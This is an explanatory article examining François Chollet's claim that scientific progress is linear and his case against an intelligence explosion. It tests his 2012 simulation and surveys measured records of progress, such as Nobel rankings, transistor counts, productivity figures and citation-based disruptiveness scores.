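# Is scientific progress linear? Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion and the problem of measuring progress

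## Chollet's claim that science advances linearly

An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating growth in the ability of AI systems, caused by AI systems designing better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, in a paragraph reprinted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than itself, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". This is an example of recursive self-improvement, a process whose output makes the process itself work better. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next, which Good did not estimate. Yudkowsky compares it to a pile of uranium, in which the reaction grows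 if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one other, and otherwise dies out.

The question now matters in practice. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the AI company Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control of AI systems.

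François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras and the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion". One of his arguments was that science already improves itself, yet its progress has not exploded.

### The argument of 2017

The argument depends on the difference between linear and exponential growth. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in each equal period, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. Starting from 100, a quantity that gains 10 a year reaches 600 after fifty years, while one that gains 7% a year reaches about 2,950. Linear growth therefore means that progress continues at a constant speed, not that it stagnates.

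A system that improves itself looks like a natural candidate for exponential growth, since the better it is, the more it can add. Chollet thought this inference wrong for any complex system in the real world. Yudkowsky quotes the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the historical argument in it comes to three premises and a conclusion:

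1. Science improves itself, and is "possibly the closest system to a recursively self-improving AI that we can observe".
2. Research input (researchers, their time, computing power and equipment) has grown exponentially.
3. Scientific progress has nevertheless been "measurably linear".
4. So an AI that improves itself should behave in the same way, and turn even exponentially growing resources into linear progress.

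Chollet stated the second premise most plainly in *François Chollet*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described science as a system that consumes exponentially more resources while its output stays linear. He also explained the feedback in the first premise, in which science produces computers and the internet, which then speed up science.

The 2017 essay gives three examples to support its third premise. Chollet wrote that physics made no greater progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950; it did "arguably, about as well". He also wrote that mathematics is not advancing significantly faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has made linear progress for decades on "essentially all of its metrics", though the passage does not name any. The first two examples compare rates of progress without giving figures. They are the judgements of someone who knows science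 well, but a reader who disagrees has nothing to check them against.

The linear claim is one support among several. Another is that intelligence depends on its situation: a brain works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone gains little. Chollet also held that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. In the essay's own summary, which Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, reproduces, the bottlenecks come first and the historical record second. Self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice because of bottlenecks, diminishing returns and counter-reactions, and "empirically, they tend to display linear or sigmoidal improvement". (A sigmoidal curve is S-shaped: it climbs faster and faster, then levels off.)

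Still, of Chollet's three arguments, only the linear claim gives a rate of progress, which it draws from the record of science. A bottleneck is a reason to expect a slowdown somewhere, but it implies no particular speed, and neither does the dependence of intelligence on its surroundings. The linear claim also drew the most direct contradiction. Boaz (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with much of Chollet's essay but disagreed on this point, holding that scientific progress has been accelerating.

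### The 2012 essay and its simulation

For the evidence, Chollet referred readers to *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012), an essay he had written five years earlier. In it, he was answering futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential scientific progress to bring about an intelligence explosion within a few decades.

He began with research input. The number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, and then grew by about a factor of ten every 50 years during the twentieth century, though he was unsure whether that growth was continuing. Computing power had also grown exponentially, but in his view progress had not. Computers had become about a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of computer science was "only a few times broader", with many of the best algorithms dating from the 1960s and 1970s. He rejected counts of papers and patents,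 the usual evidence for exponential progress, because they track how many people work in a field and so measure input. That objection is sound, but at this point in the essay he offered no better measure. His case for linearity was that "the general impression you get is that scientific progress has really been linear".

Chollet explained the impression by arguing that the first people in a field make the discoveries that are both important and easy. Claude Shannon founded information theory with a single paper in 1948, and Chollet wrote that no one who has joined the field since will match its impact. After each major discovery, the effort needed to reach the next one "gets multiplied by a certain factor".

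He then built a small simulation to see whether difficulty grows exponentially. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries. The program gives each one an impact and a required effort, each drawn at random from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. Researchers arrive one after another. Each can put in 100 points of effort over a career and picks the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact that this effort allows. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem.

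Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet read this as an exponential decline. He concluded that science gets exponentially harder while the resources devoted to it grow exponentially, so the two effects cancel out and progress is linear.

Chollet anticipated the objection that fields do not stay fixed. The transistor, for example, opened up a new field and so added to the pool of possible discoveries. He answered by treating such paradigm shifts as higher-order discoveries, which come from a finite pool of their own and follow the same model. New fields would then open at a linear rate, and progress within each field would also be linear.

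### Testing the simulation

The three averages do not decline exponentially, which would require each to be the same fraction of the one before it. The second researcher contributed 0.39 times as much as the first, and the third contributed 0.79 times as much as the second. Had the first ratio held, the third would have contributed 120 points instead of 246.

The model's assumptions are simple enough to calculate the curve it actually follows, though the calculation here is this reference's own. The 100 discoveries can be plotted as points scattered evenly over a square, with effort on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical axis. Researchers who want the most impact for their effort start with the discoveries that have the highest ratio of impact to effort. These lie in a narrow triangle along the left side of the square, with its point at the bottom-left corner and its base along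 the top. As these run out, researchers accept lower ratios and the triangle widens.

Now let the triangle become twice as wide. It holds twice as many discoveries. Their average impact has not changed (it stays at two thirds of the maximum, about 67 points), so total impact has doubled. But their average effort has doubled as well, so the total effort is four times what it was. Total impact therefore grows with the square root of total effort. With Chollet's numbers:

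total impact ≈ 81.6 × √(total effort)

The formula gives the first researcher 816 points, from about twelve discoveries that each take roughly eight points of effort. The second makes about five more discoveries, worth 338 points, and the third about four, worth 260. All three scores are slightly above Chollet's averages, probably because a real researcher cannot make a fraction of a discovery and so leaves some effort unused.

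| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Square-root formula | Constant ratio of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| Second | 310 | 338 | 310 |
| Third | 246 | 260 | 120 |
| Tenth | not given | 132 | less than 1 |

The difference matters when effort grows exponentially. The square root of an exponential is another exponential with half the growth rate, so if total effort doubles every 15 years, total impact doubles every 30. As long as good discoveries remain, Chollet's model therefore turns exponential effort into slower exponential progress. By his own figure, the number of scientists grows tenfold every 50 years. If total effort grew at the same pace, each half-century should bring about 3.2 times as much progress as the one before. Yet Chollet judges that physics did about as well in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first.

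The exponential growth eventually ends. The formula holds for about the first 17 researchers, who spend a third of the effort that the whole pool requires and collect two thirds of its impact. The remaining discoveries yield less impact for the same effort. If effort grows exponentially, progress is fastest when half of the pool's total effort has been spent, then slows, and stops when the pool is empty, so the full curve is S-shaped. The middle of an S-curve looks nearly straight. Here, progress stays within 20% of its top speed while total effort grows by a factor of about 2.7, which takes about 21 years if effort grows tenfold every 50 years. Chollet was right that a larger pool changes only the scale of the curve. But a larger pool also makes the exponential phase last longer, and he acknowledged that with an unlimited supply of discoveries, progress would be proportional to effort.

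A second problem would remain even if the decline had been exponential. Chollet's simulation tracks progress per researcher, but his conclusion is about progress over the years. If every researcher achieved 39% of what the previous one did, the total could never pass about 1,307 points, however many people joined the field. The first three researchers in his simulation already reach 1,357. Exponential growth in the number of researchers would only make the field approach that limit sooner. For the two exponentials to cancel, a researcher's impact must halve each time the cumulative number of researchers doubles. Then twice as many people each achieve half as much, and every doubling adds the same amount. In the simulation, each doubling cuts a researcher's impact by only about 29% until the pool runs low.

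Chollet needed a logarithmic relation, in which each equal step of progress requires multiplying total effort by the same factor. Such a relation is coherent, and Yudkowsky described it in 2013 as the "intelligence fizzle", one of three scenarios for AI that improves itself. He based it on the exponentially large number of options that many computing problems involve. A pool of discoveries with a different mix of impact and effort could also produce this relation, but the even mix that Chollet picked does not. Chollet wrote that he picked it "because I have no data".

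His treatment of paradigm shifts has the same problem. If new fields of equal size opened at a steady rate, their S-curves could well add up to a roughly straight line for science as a whole. This may be the most promising way to reach his conclusion. But progress would then be linear because the rate is steady, and Chollet obtained that rate by applying the same model to the shifts themselves. When worked through in the same way, the model implies that new fields open at an exponential rate until the supply of possible shifts runs low.

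### How much Chollet claimed for it

Chollet called the model "simple" and "convincing" near the start of the 2012 essay, but by the end he was far more modest. He wrote that someone would need to gather data to confirm or refute it, that he did not have the time, and that readers should take it as something from "a random blog". In the 2017 essay, which refers back to this one, he dropped that caution and described what had been a general impression as "measurably linear", with no measurement in between. He later added a note to the top of the 2012 essay saying that a 2018 survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen now supplied the data. Both essays predate that survey, so the claim did not originally rest on it, whatever support the survey gives.

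In the 2019 interview, Chollet again qualified his claim, saying he had an argument for questioning a dominant story, not a mathematical proof. He also suggested a different reason for linear progress, which is that research resources adjust to maintain it because the scientific community expects it. If investment falls and progress slows, easier discoveries remain available until someone makes them, much as in a market.

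This second explanation is in tension with how he uses the first. In the 2012 essay, he attributes the pace of science to the difficulty of the remaining discoveries, which an AI would face too. If the pace instead depends on how much effort people choose to supply, then the historical record partly reflects human expectations and budgets, and a research system that expanded its own effort regardless of them could depart from the linear trend.

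## The objection that the claim names no unit

Most early replies to Chollet's essay answered his claim of linear progress with a curve of something else, such as world output or population. None of these critics began by asking what Chollet had counted when he called progress linear, although the shape of any curve depends on the quantity plotted.

### The curves that critics offered

In the 2017 essay, Chollet claimed that progress is linear in modern science, in the problem-solving ability of civilization, and in complex systems in general. Evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

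The general version of Chollet's claim is the easiest to refute. It holds that no complex system in the real world follows the rule X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, with a greater than 1, which is the formula for exponential growth. Yudkowsky, replying for MIRI, called this "refuted by a single glance at world GDP", the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. In the thread *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, a commenter added population growth and nuclear chain reactions. These counterexamples succeed because one exception defeats a universal rule, and nobody disputes the units, which are inflation-adjusted dollars, people and neutrons. All such growth eventually levels off, as Chollet's word "sigmoidal" allows, but that doesn't rule out an explosion, since the chain reaction in a bomb levels off too.

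However, Yudkowsky wrote that he "broadly" agreed with Chollet about the recent history of science. He blamed the slow pace on human bureaucracies and did not expect a single unified agent to have the same problem. He also thought physics might be running out of discoveries. So he accepted the description of progress as linear without asking what unit it was measured in, but disputed what it implies for AI.

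Crivello replied to the claim about civilization that "we've already been going exponential, by a lot of metrics". He cited world population and GDP per person over the last 500 years, and preferred GDP per person because it shows growth in productivity and not just in the number of people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano went further in a comment on *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post by the computer scientist Ed Felten on Princeton CITP's blog. Christiano wrote that population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. At those rates it doubles in about 69,000, 6,900, 690 and 70 years. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so this is faster than exponential.

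Boaz argued that science accelerates because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. But this feedback is also Chollet's first premise, so it cannot show which of them is right. Boaz also did not identify any quantity that has accelerated.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies* (2017), objected to Chollet's certainty but did not address the linear claim. He wrote that Chollet's essay falls far short of computer science's standard for showing that something is impossible, though he found some of its criticisms valuable.

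### Performance and usefulness

The LessWrong commenter came closest to naming the missing unit. Chollet had written that the numbers of programmers and transistors had grown exponentially for decades, yet computers were "only incrementally more useful to us" than in 2012, 2002 or 1992. The commenter called this claim about usefulness subjective and unjustified, argued that computer performance had grown exponentially by various measures, and gave two reasons why people might experience that growth as linear.

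One is Weber's law, which holds that people notice proportional changes rather than absolute ones. Kevin Kenny, another reader of Felten's series, gave the example of a ledger entry, which takes perhaps a minute by hand, a couple of seconds with an adding machine and a hundredth of a second with a punched-card tabulator. These are huge improvements, but when a machine already performs a billion operations a second, nobody notices another hundred.

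The commenter's other reason is diminishing marginal utility, which means that the more of something people have, the less they gain from a further unit of it. If Weber's law explains the impression of linear progress, then that impression is misleading, and Chollet's "general impression" of science may mislead in the same way. Diminishing utility, by contrast, is a real effect. If a computer that runs a thousand times faster is only a few times more useful, then usefulness really has grown slowly, and Chollet would be right about usefulness while the commenter would be right about performance.

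Felten, who also doubts that AI will cause an explosion, made a similar point in the second post of his series for Princeton CITP. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold in fifty years, but people value it only for what they can turn it into, such as better health, and each further doubling helps less.

### Two ratings for the same chess program

Felten's example from AI was chess. The best programs had improved almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms grew exponentially. He measured the programs' skill by Elo rating, in which a player rated 100 points above another should score 64% against the other. Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in quality.

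In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that the mathematics allows either description. He defined a second rating, ExpElo, by exponentiating the Elo rating. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings predicts the same results as the difference between their Elo ratings. Chess programs had been gaining about 50 Elo points a year. If ExpElo is scaled so that doubling it doubles the odds of winning, the same programs improved by about 33% a year. Over thirty years, that comes to 1,500 Elo points, or a 5,600-fold gain in ExpElo.

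Felten argued that Elo is the natural choice. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. These facts show that he did not pick the measure to suit his conclusion, but not that a step from 1400 to 1600 is as large an improvement as a step from 3200 to 3400.

A reader, Sami Liedes, then stated outright that intelligences can only be ranked from worse to better, so any number attached to them is arbitrary, and the speed at which it grows is no evidence of a general trend. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess" but answered that other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of images that a program labels wrongly. Another reader doubted that this was enough, asking whether a student who scores 75% on a mathematics test is 50% better at mathematics than one who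 scores 50%.

### Equal steps and the interval scale

Chollet's comparison of physics before and after 1950 faces the same objection. Almost everyone would agree that physicists knew more in 1950 than in 1900, and more again in 2000. But "about as well" compares the sizes of the two gaps, which requires more than a ranking. It requires an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, as on a thermometer. The table gives three sets of scores for physics, all consistent with that ranking.

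| Scores for 1900, 1950 and 2000 | Gain to 1950 | Gain to 2000 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 50, 100 | 50 | 50 | steady |
| 1, 10, 100 | 9 | 90 | accelerating |
| 0, 90, 100 | 90 | 10 | slowing |

Even when everyone can count the thing in question, whether its growth looks linear still depends on the unit. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. In 40 years it doubles twenty times and grows about a millionfold, which is explosive growth. Measured in doublings, the same improvement is linear, at half a unit per year.

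A suitable choice of unit can turn any record that only rises into a straight line. If we measure each state of knowledge by the date on which scientists reached it, knowledge grows by one year per year, and progress is "measurably linear" whatever happens. The claim is informative only if Chollet has a reason for choosing his unit other than that it makes the line straight.

AI researchers face this problem with their own charts. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026) compares two popular ones. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and this has risen exponentially. The research group Epoch AI combines many test scores into one index, which has risen in a nearly straight line. The essay calls them "essentially the same picture with a transformed y-axis". Anthropic's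 Claude Opus 4.5 managed tasks of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, managed tasks of 719 minutes. If minutes measured ability, that single update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5, but counted in doublings it is an advance of about 1.3.

Chollet's sentence can still be meaningful without a unit, because people can often compare the sizes of gaps as well as rank things. In the same essay's example, the United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is plainly larger. Someone who knows physics well can similarly compare the field's progress in the two half-centuries. If many physicists made such comparisons and their answers were consistent with one another, the answers would provide a rough interval scale.

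### Chollet's answer

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Chollet again dismissed papers and patents as measures of input. He said the output of science is the knowledge it generates, or "the scope and significance of the problems that we solve". If that output grew exponentially, the significance of each year's discoveries would too, either because discoveries came faster or because each one mattered more. He believed that the number of papers grows exponentially while the average paper matters less than it used to, and he guessed that their combined significance adds up to roughly linear progress.

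This improves on the essays by giving a rule for combining discoveries, which is to add up their significance. It also raises the standard that the numbers have to meet. Suppose experts rate ten discoveries from one decade at 5 each and six from the next decade at 9 each. The totals are 50 and 54, so science has sped up slightly. If the experts had started their scale at a different point, so that every rating was 5 higher, the gap between any two discoveries would be the same, but the totals would be 100 and 84, and science would have slowed down.

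Adding up significance therefore requires a true zero, a rating that means no significance at all, and so does saying that one amount is a multiple of another. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Chollet wrote in 2012 that people did not understand physics "50 times better" in 1990 than in 1940. Nobody can accept or deny that understanding grew fiftyfold without knowing what zero understanding would be.

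Chollet cited Collison and Nielsen's survey as an attempt to measure significance. He was right to look for this kind of evidence, because critics can at least examine the survey's procedure.

### GDP is not a unit of science either

GDP has a unit, which is part of its appeal to the critics, but it measures the economy rather than scientific progress. If the population doubled and everyone worked with the same tools and knowledge, world GDP would roughly double without any new science. GDP per person avoids that problem, but it still rises when firms buy more machines, a larger share of people take paid work, or a poor country adopts techniques that others invented long ago. It also barely reflects some discoveries that any scientist would count as progress, such as a better theory of how galaxies form.

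The choice of scale is open here as well. Another LessWrong commenter observed that people state GDP growth in percent because they believe it is exponential, and Felten recommended this habit as a way to recognise exponential growth. But an economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, so its growth is linear when counted in doublings. The habit reflects what economists find convenient and cannot establish that people became better at solving problems by the same percentage. Crivello must therefore justify counting dollars rather than doublings, just as Chollet must justify his unit.

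Christiano's population figures are more convincing because the doublings came faster and faster, which is good evidence that human societies have not always grown at a steady pace. But the figures cover many thousands of years, mostly before modern science began, and population is an even less direct measure of science than GDP.

### What a fixed measure can show

The purpose of a measurement can be a reason to prefer one unit to another. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how much a better AI speeds up the design of the next one. In his second post, Felten supposed that designing machines is like playing chess, where exponentially growing input brings only equal steps of output. If a machine's intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, over a time T it will grow roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line.

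That calculation assumes that a measure like Elo sets the speed of the next round. The result can be very different if a measure like ExpElo sets it instead. When Elo rises with the logarithm of the input, ExpElo rises with some power of the input. If that power is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is higher, growth is faster than exponential. These cases all fit the same straight line on the chess chart, because the chart does not record what skill contributes to research.

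Once someone has chosen a measure and given a reason for it, records can show whether keeping up the same pace takes more and more research input. Suppose that manufacturers of the chip from earlier, whose transistor count doubles every two years, need twice as many researchers after each decade to keep this up. Measured in doublings per researcher, research productivity halves every ten years. Measured in transistors added per researcher, it rises sixteenfold, because each year adds 32 times as many transistors as a decade earlier and only twice as many people do the work. Both figures are correct, and whichever one is used, doubling the count every two years takes twice as many researchers as it did a decade earlier.

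Chollet could make this part of his argument without the word "linear". The rising effort required for research would slow an AI that improves itself only if that effort rose faster than the research capacity the AI gained from each improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, if AI automates AI research, these gains in capacity could overcome the diminishing returns.

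## What measured records of progress show

Several groups of researchers have measured scientific progress, and depending on what they count, their measure rises exponentially, rises linearly, levels off or falls. Most groups also find that keeping up the same pace takes more and more research input.

### Prize-winning discoveries

The evidence Chollet adopted came from Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Their article in The Atlantic, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), describes how they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might compare the Compton effect (1927 prize) with giant magnetoresistance (2007 prize). For each decade, Collison and Nielsen then calculated how likely a discovery from that decade was to be rated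 above one from another decade. This score tracks the pace of progress, so a flat line would mean linear growth.

The curves differ by field, though Chollet described them as flat in every one. According to Clancy's summary in *Science is getting harder*, physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, the years of the quantum revolution, and lower ratings to those of later decades. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century rated higher than those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half.

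Even if the curves had been flat, they would not have measured amounts of progress. The 1920s would win every comparison with the 1970s whether physicists judged each 1920s discovery to be 1% more important than every 1970s discovery or a hundred times as important. Where respondents disagree, a statistician could turn the win rates into ratings, as chess officials do, but such ratings lack the true zero that Chollet needs to add up significance.

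The survey also covers only discoveries that won Nobel Prizes. The committees award at most one prize per field each year, so the number of winning discoveries cannot grow with the number of scientists. Clancy reasons that the best discovery from a large pool should usually beat the best from a small one. The pool grew substantially between 1950 and 1980, yet the winning discoveries in chemistry and medicine did not improve. This suggests that important discoveries became rarer relative to the number of people looking for them.

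The record stops at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize when Collison and Nielsen wrote. Until the 1970s, about 90% of the prize-winning papers were less than twenty years old at the time of the award, but by 2015 the figure was closer to 50%. This may be because newer work is weaker, or because the committees are working through a backlog.

### Transistors, crops and years of life

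Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared progress in several technologies with the research effort behind it. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a growth rate of roughly 35% a year with continuous compounding. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so they conclude that research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. Other ways of adding up the industry's spending put the fall at a factor of between 8 and 26. Exponentially growing input did produce exponentially growing output here, at least when output is measured in transistors per chip.

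Many people objected to dividing a percentage by a headcount. They saw no reason to compare the growth rate of transistors with the level of researchers if both numbers grow exponentially. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls exponential growth an odd baseline, because each new doubling adds millions of times as many transistors as a doubling in the early 1970s did. By that count, each researcher in 2014 added about 165,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in 1971.

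In Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?*, Scott Alexander, who attended a conference about the paper, relays co-author Michael Webb's answer. Webb thinks of a discovery as something that shrinks transistors by a certain percentage. A new material that makes them 5% smaller along one dimension lets 5% more fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million. Each discovery therefore counts as one percentage step, and the number of steps per researcher has fallen.

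This is a good reason to use percentages because it is based on how engineers improve chips. It does not apply to every field, and Bloom and colleagues do not claim that it does. They call their unit a convenient definition and suggest that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" For medicine, they use an absolute measure instead, the years of life that falling death rates save per thousand people.

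Chollet's remark that medicine makes linear progress on nearly all its metrics roughly fits the figures for heart disease, where the yearly gain went up and down between 1968 and 2011 without a large trend. Progress against cancer sped up and later slowed. The yearly gain peaked at more than 100 years of life per thousand people around 1990, then fell to about 60 in the 2000s. From 1975 to 2006, the gain per published cancer study fell by a factor of 1.2, and the gain per clinical trial fell by a factor of 4.8.

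### Should anyone have expected more?

Alexander argues that one should expect steady progress from exponentially growing input, because progress proportional to input would lead to absurd results. Perhaps ten people founded experimental psychology and made ten discoveries worth a page each in a textbook. About a hundred thousand people now work in the field, and nobody expects a hundred thousand such discoveries from each generation. Similarly, if economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would have risen from 2% a year to about 50%.

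The examples show that progress does not grow in proportion to the number of researchers. They are weaker evidence that it stays constant, because it could also grow more slowly than the workforce. If discoveries grew with the square root of the workforce, psychology would now produce about a thousand major ones per generation, which is high but not obviously ridiculous.

Alexander's "constant" also covers two kinds of growth. Marathon records and the number of known chemical elements improve by roughly equal steps, while transistor counts and the economy grow exponentially, by roughly equal percentages. Only the first kind supports Chollet's claim that exponential input yields linear output. Alexander admits that he has said what to expect without explaining why, though he favours the same explanation as Chollet, that researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

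### A straight line in productivity

The measure closest to Chollet's straight line comes from economics and is called total factor productivity, or TFP. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains that economists estimate it indirectly, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from GDP growth and treating the remainder as a measure of technology.

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that total factor productivity (TFP) in many countries grows by a steady amount each year, not by a steady percentage as textbook models assume. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested this pattern more formally. If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has since gained about 0.025 each year. That gain was 2.5% at the start but only 1% sixty years later, when TFP had reached about 2.5.

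The simplest test in Thomas Philippon's 2022 paper fits a straight line and an exponential curve to total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983 and extends both to 2019. The exponential ends far above actual TFP, while the line stays close to it. The line also forecast better in most of the 23 countries examined, where the exponential model's errors in forecasts ten years ahead were 30% to 60% larger. *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays a LessWrong response to the paper, which found that exponentials fit the longer-run trends better and that the line's recent advantage comes more from assumptions about random error than from the shape of growth.

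Even on Philippon's account, the line has steepened over time. Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly gain in the United States more than tripled between the 1930s and 1950, and Philippon finds earlier breaks in the late 1600s and the early 1800s. Over four centuries, these increasingly steep straight segments amount to an acceleration. Someone in 1925 could have confidently extended the existing line and been badly wrong by 1950.

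Of the records covered here, the American economy since about 1930 fits Chollet's pattern best. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. They measure growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in percent. If absolute amounts are the better measure, the fall is closer to 23-fold, which is still very large. But TFP also changes when workers move to better-run firms, and much of science never affects it.

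### Papers and the phrases in their titles

Among measures of science itself, paper counts rise most steeply. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, found that the number published each year doubles about every 12 years in astronomy, 16 in physics and 19 in biomedicine. Chollet dismissed such counts as measures of input, and the data support him for most of the twentieth century, when the numbers of papers and authors grew at similar rates. But Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023. Researchers may be discovering more or dividing the same findings among more papers.

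Milojević wanted a measure that does not rise just because people publish more. She split the titles of about 20 million articles into phrases such as "scanning tunneling microscopy" and counted how many different phrases occur in a fixed batch of 10,000. A field whose papers all deal with the same few topics scores low. The number of papers grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold, but the number of different phrases per batch grew only by a factor of a few. She concluded that the range of topics science covers expands "on linear scales", which is closer to most people's intuition about knowledge.

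Her curves are less regular than that phrase suggests. The curve for physics, which runs from 1893 to 2009, is nearly flat in the first decades of the twentieth century, rises rapidly from the late 1950s, and rises more slowly after the mid-1980s. The early stretch is flat even though relativity and quantum mechanics were developed then, because her physics data come only from American journals and most of the founders of those theories published in Europe. According to Clancy, her 2022 update for all of science shows a fairly steady rise over much of the century that gradually stopped after the 1970s and has recently reversed slightly.

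The count also cannot grow exponentially for long, whatever scientists discover, because a batch of 10,000 phrases cannot contain more than 10,000 different ones. Each batch reflects how many topics researchers are working on at the time, rather than everything they have learned so far, so a field could solve one problem after another without its score rising.

### The dispute over disruptiveness

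Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used citations to judge whether new work replaces older work or builds on it. For any paper, let F be the number of later papers that cite it without citing the works in its reference list, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only the works in its reference list. Its score is then:

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

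A score of 1 means that no one who cites the paper also cites its predecessors, and −1 means that everyone who cites the paper does. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

Across 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Newspapers took this as evidence that science was slowing down. But the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed almost constant while the total number of papers rose sharply. This lesser-known result would support Chollet, because a constant number per year means that the cumulative number of highly disruptive papers grows linearly.

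The decline is now in doubt. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, noticed that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because B and R are zero. The data contained about 970,000 papers with a score of 1, but a bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the published charts. Of 100 papers sampled from a similar database, all with a score of 1 and no recorded references, 93 had references that the database had missed. Such gaps were more common for older papers, so better record-keeping over time would look like a decline in disruptiveness.

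Nature published this criticism in August 2026 together with a reply. Park, Leahey and Funk ran their critics' statistical model in an earlier version of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and still found a significant decline. They also found that a fifth of the works they could match in the critics' main dataset were not research. The dataset included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books, none of which cite anything.

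Both sides seem to have a point. The decline that remains in the reply is 0.082 on the index, far less than the original drops of 0.36 and 0.48, but according to the reply it about equals the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The critics have also softened their claim. In the title of their published comment, as given in an announcement by their university, VUB, they now claim that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline. The near-constant number of highly disruptive papers also needs checking, since it may include papers that score 1 only because their references are missing.

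Another problem is that longer reference lists lower a paper's disruptiveness score by giving later authors more chances to cite its predecessors. After adjusting for this, Alexander Petersen and colleagues found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all*.

The index would not be a unit of progress even if citation records were perfect. Kohn and Sham's Nobel-winning paper on their method for calculating electronic structure scores −0.22 because it extended an existing theorem and people kept citing both. *Rethinking scientific progress in the social sciences* argues that most scientific progress is cumulative in this way. If so, the index gives low scores to much of the work that advances science.

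### Patents without a slowdown

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the idea that discoveries are getting harder. It uses 45 years of patents from all American firms to separate turning research into ideas from turning ideas into growth, two steps that Bloom and colleagues had combined. Patents per unit of research input have risen, and patenting is still associated with faster productivity growth about as reliably as before. The growth that firms achieve apart from their patents has declined.

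Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may have become harder to sell, which would place the friction outside the laboratory. Patents have risen per unit of input, and Chollet's objection that they merely track the number of people at work does not explain this. What the rise means depends largely on whether a patent represented the same amount of invention in 2020 as in 1980, and firms have reasons to file patents that have little to do with how much they have invented.

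| What is counted | Period | Shape of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | exponential |
| Papers per year in physics | twentieth century | exponential, with a dip in the Second World War |
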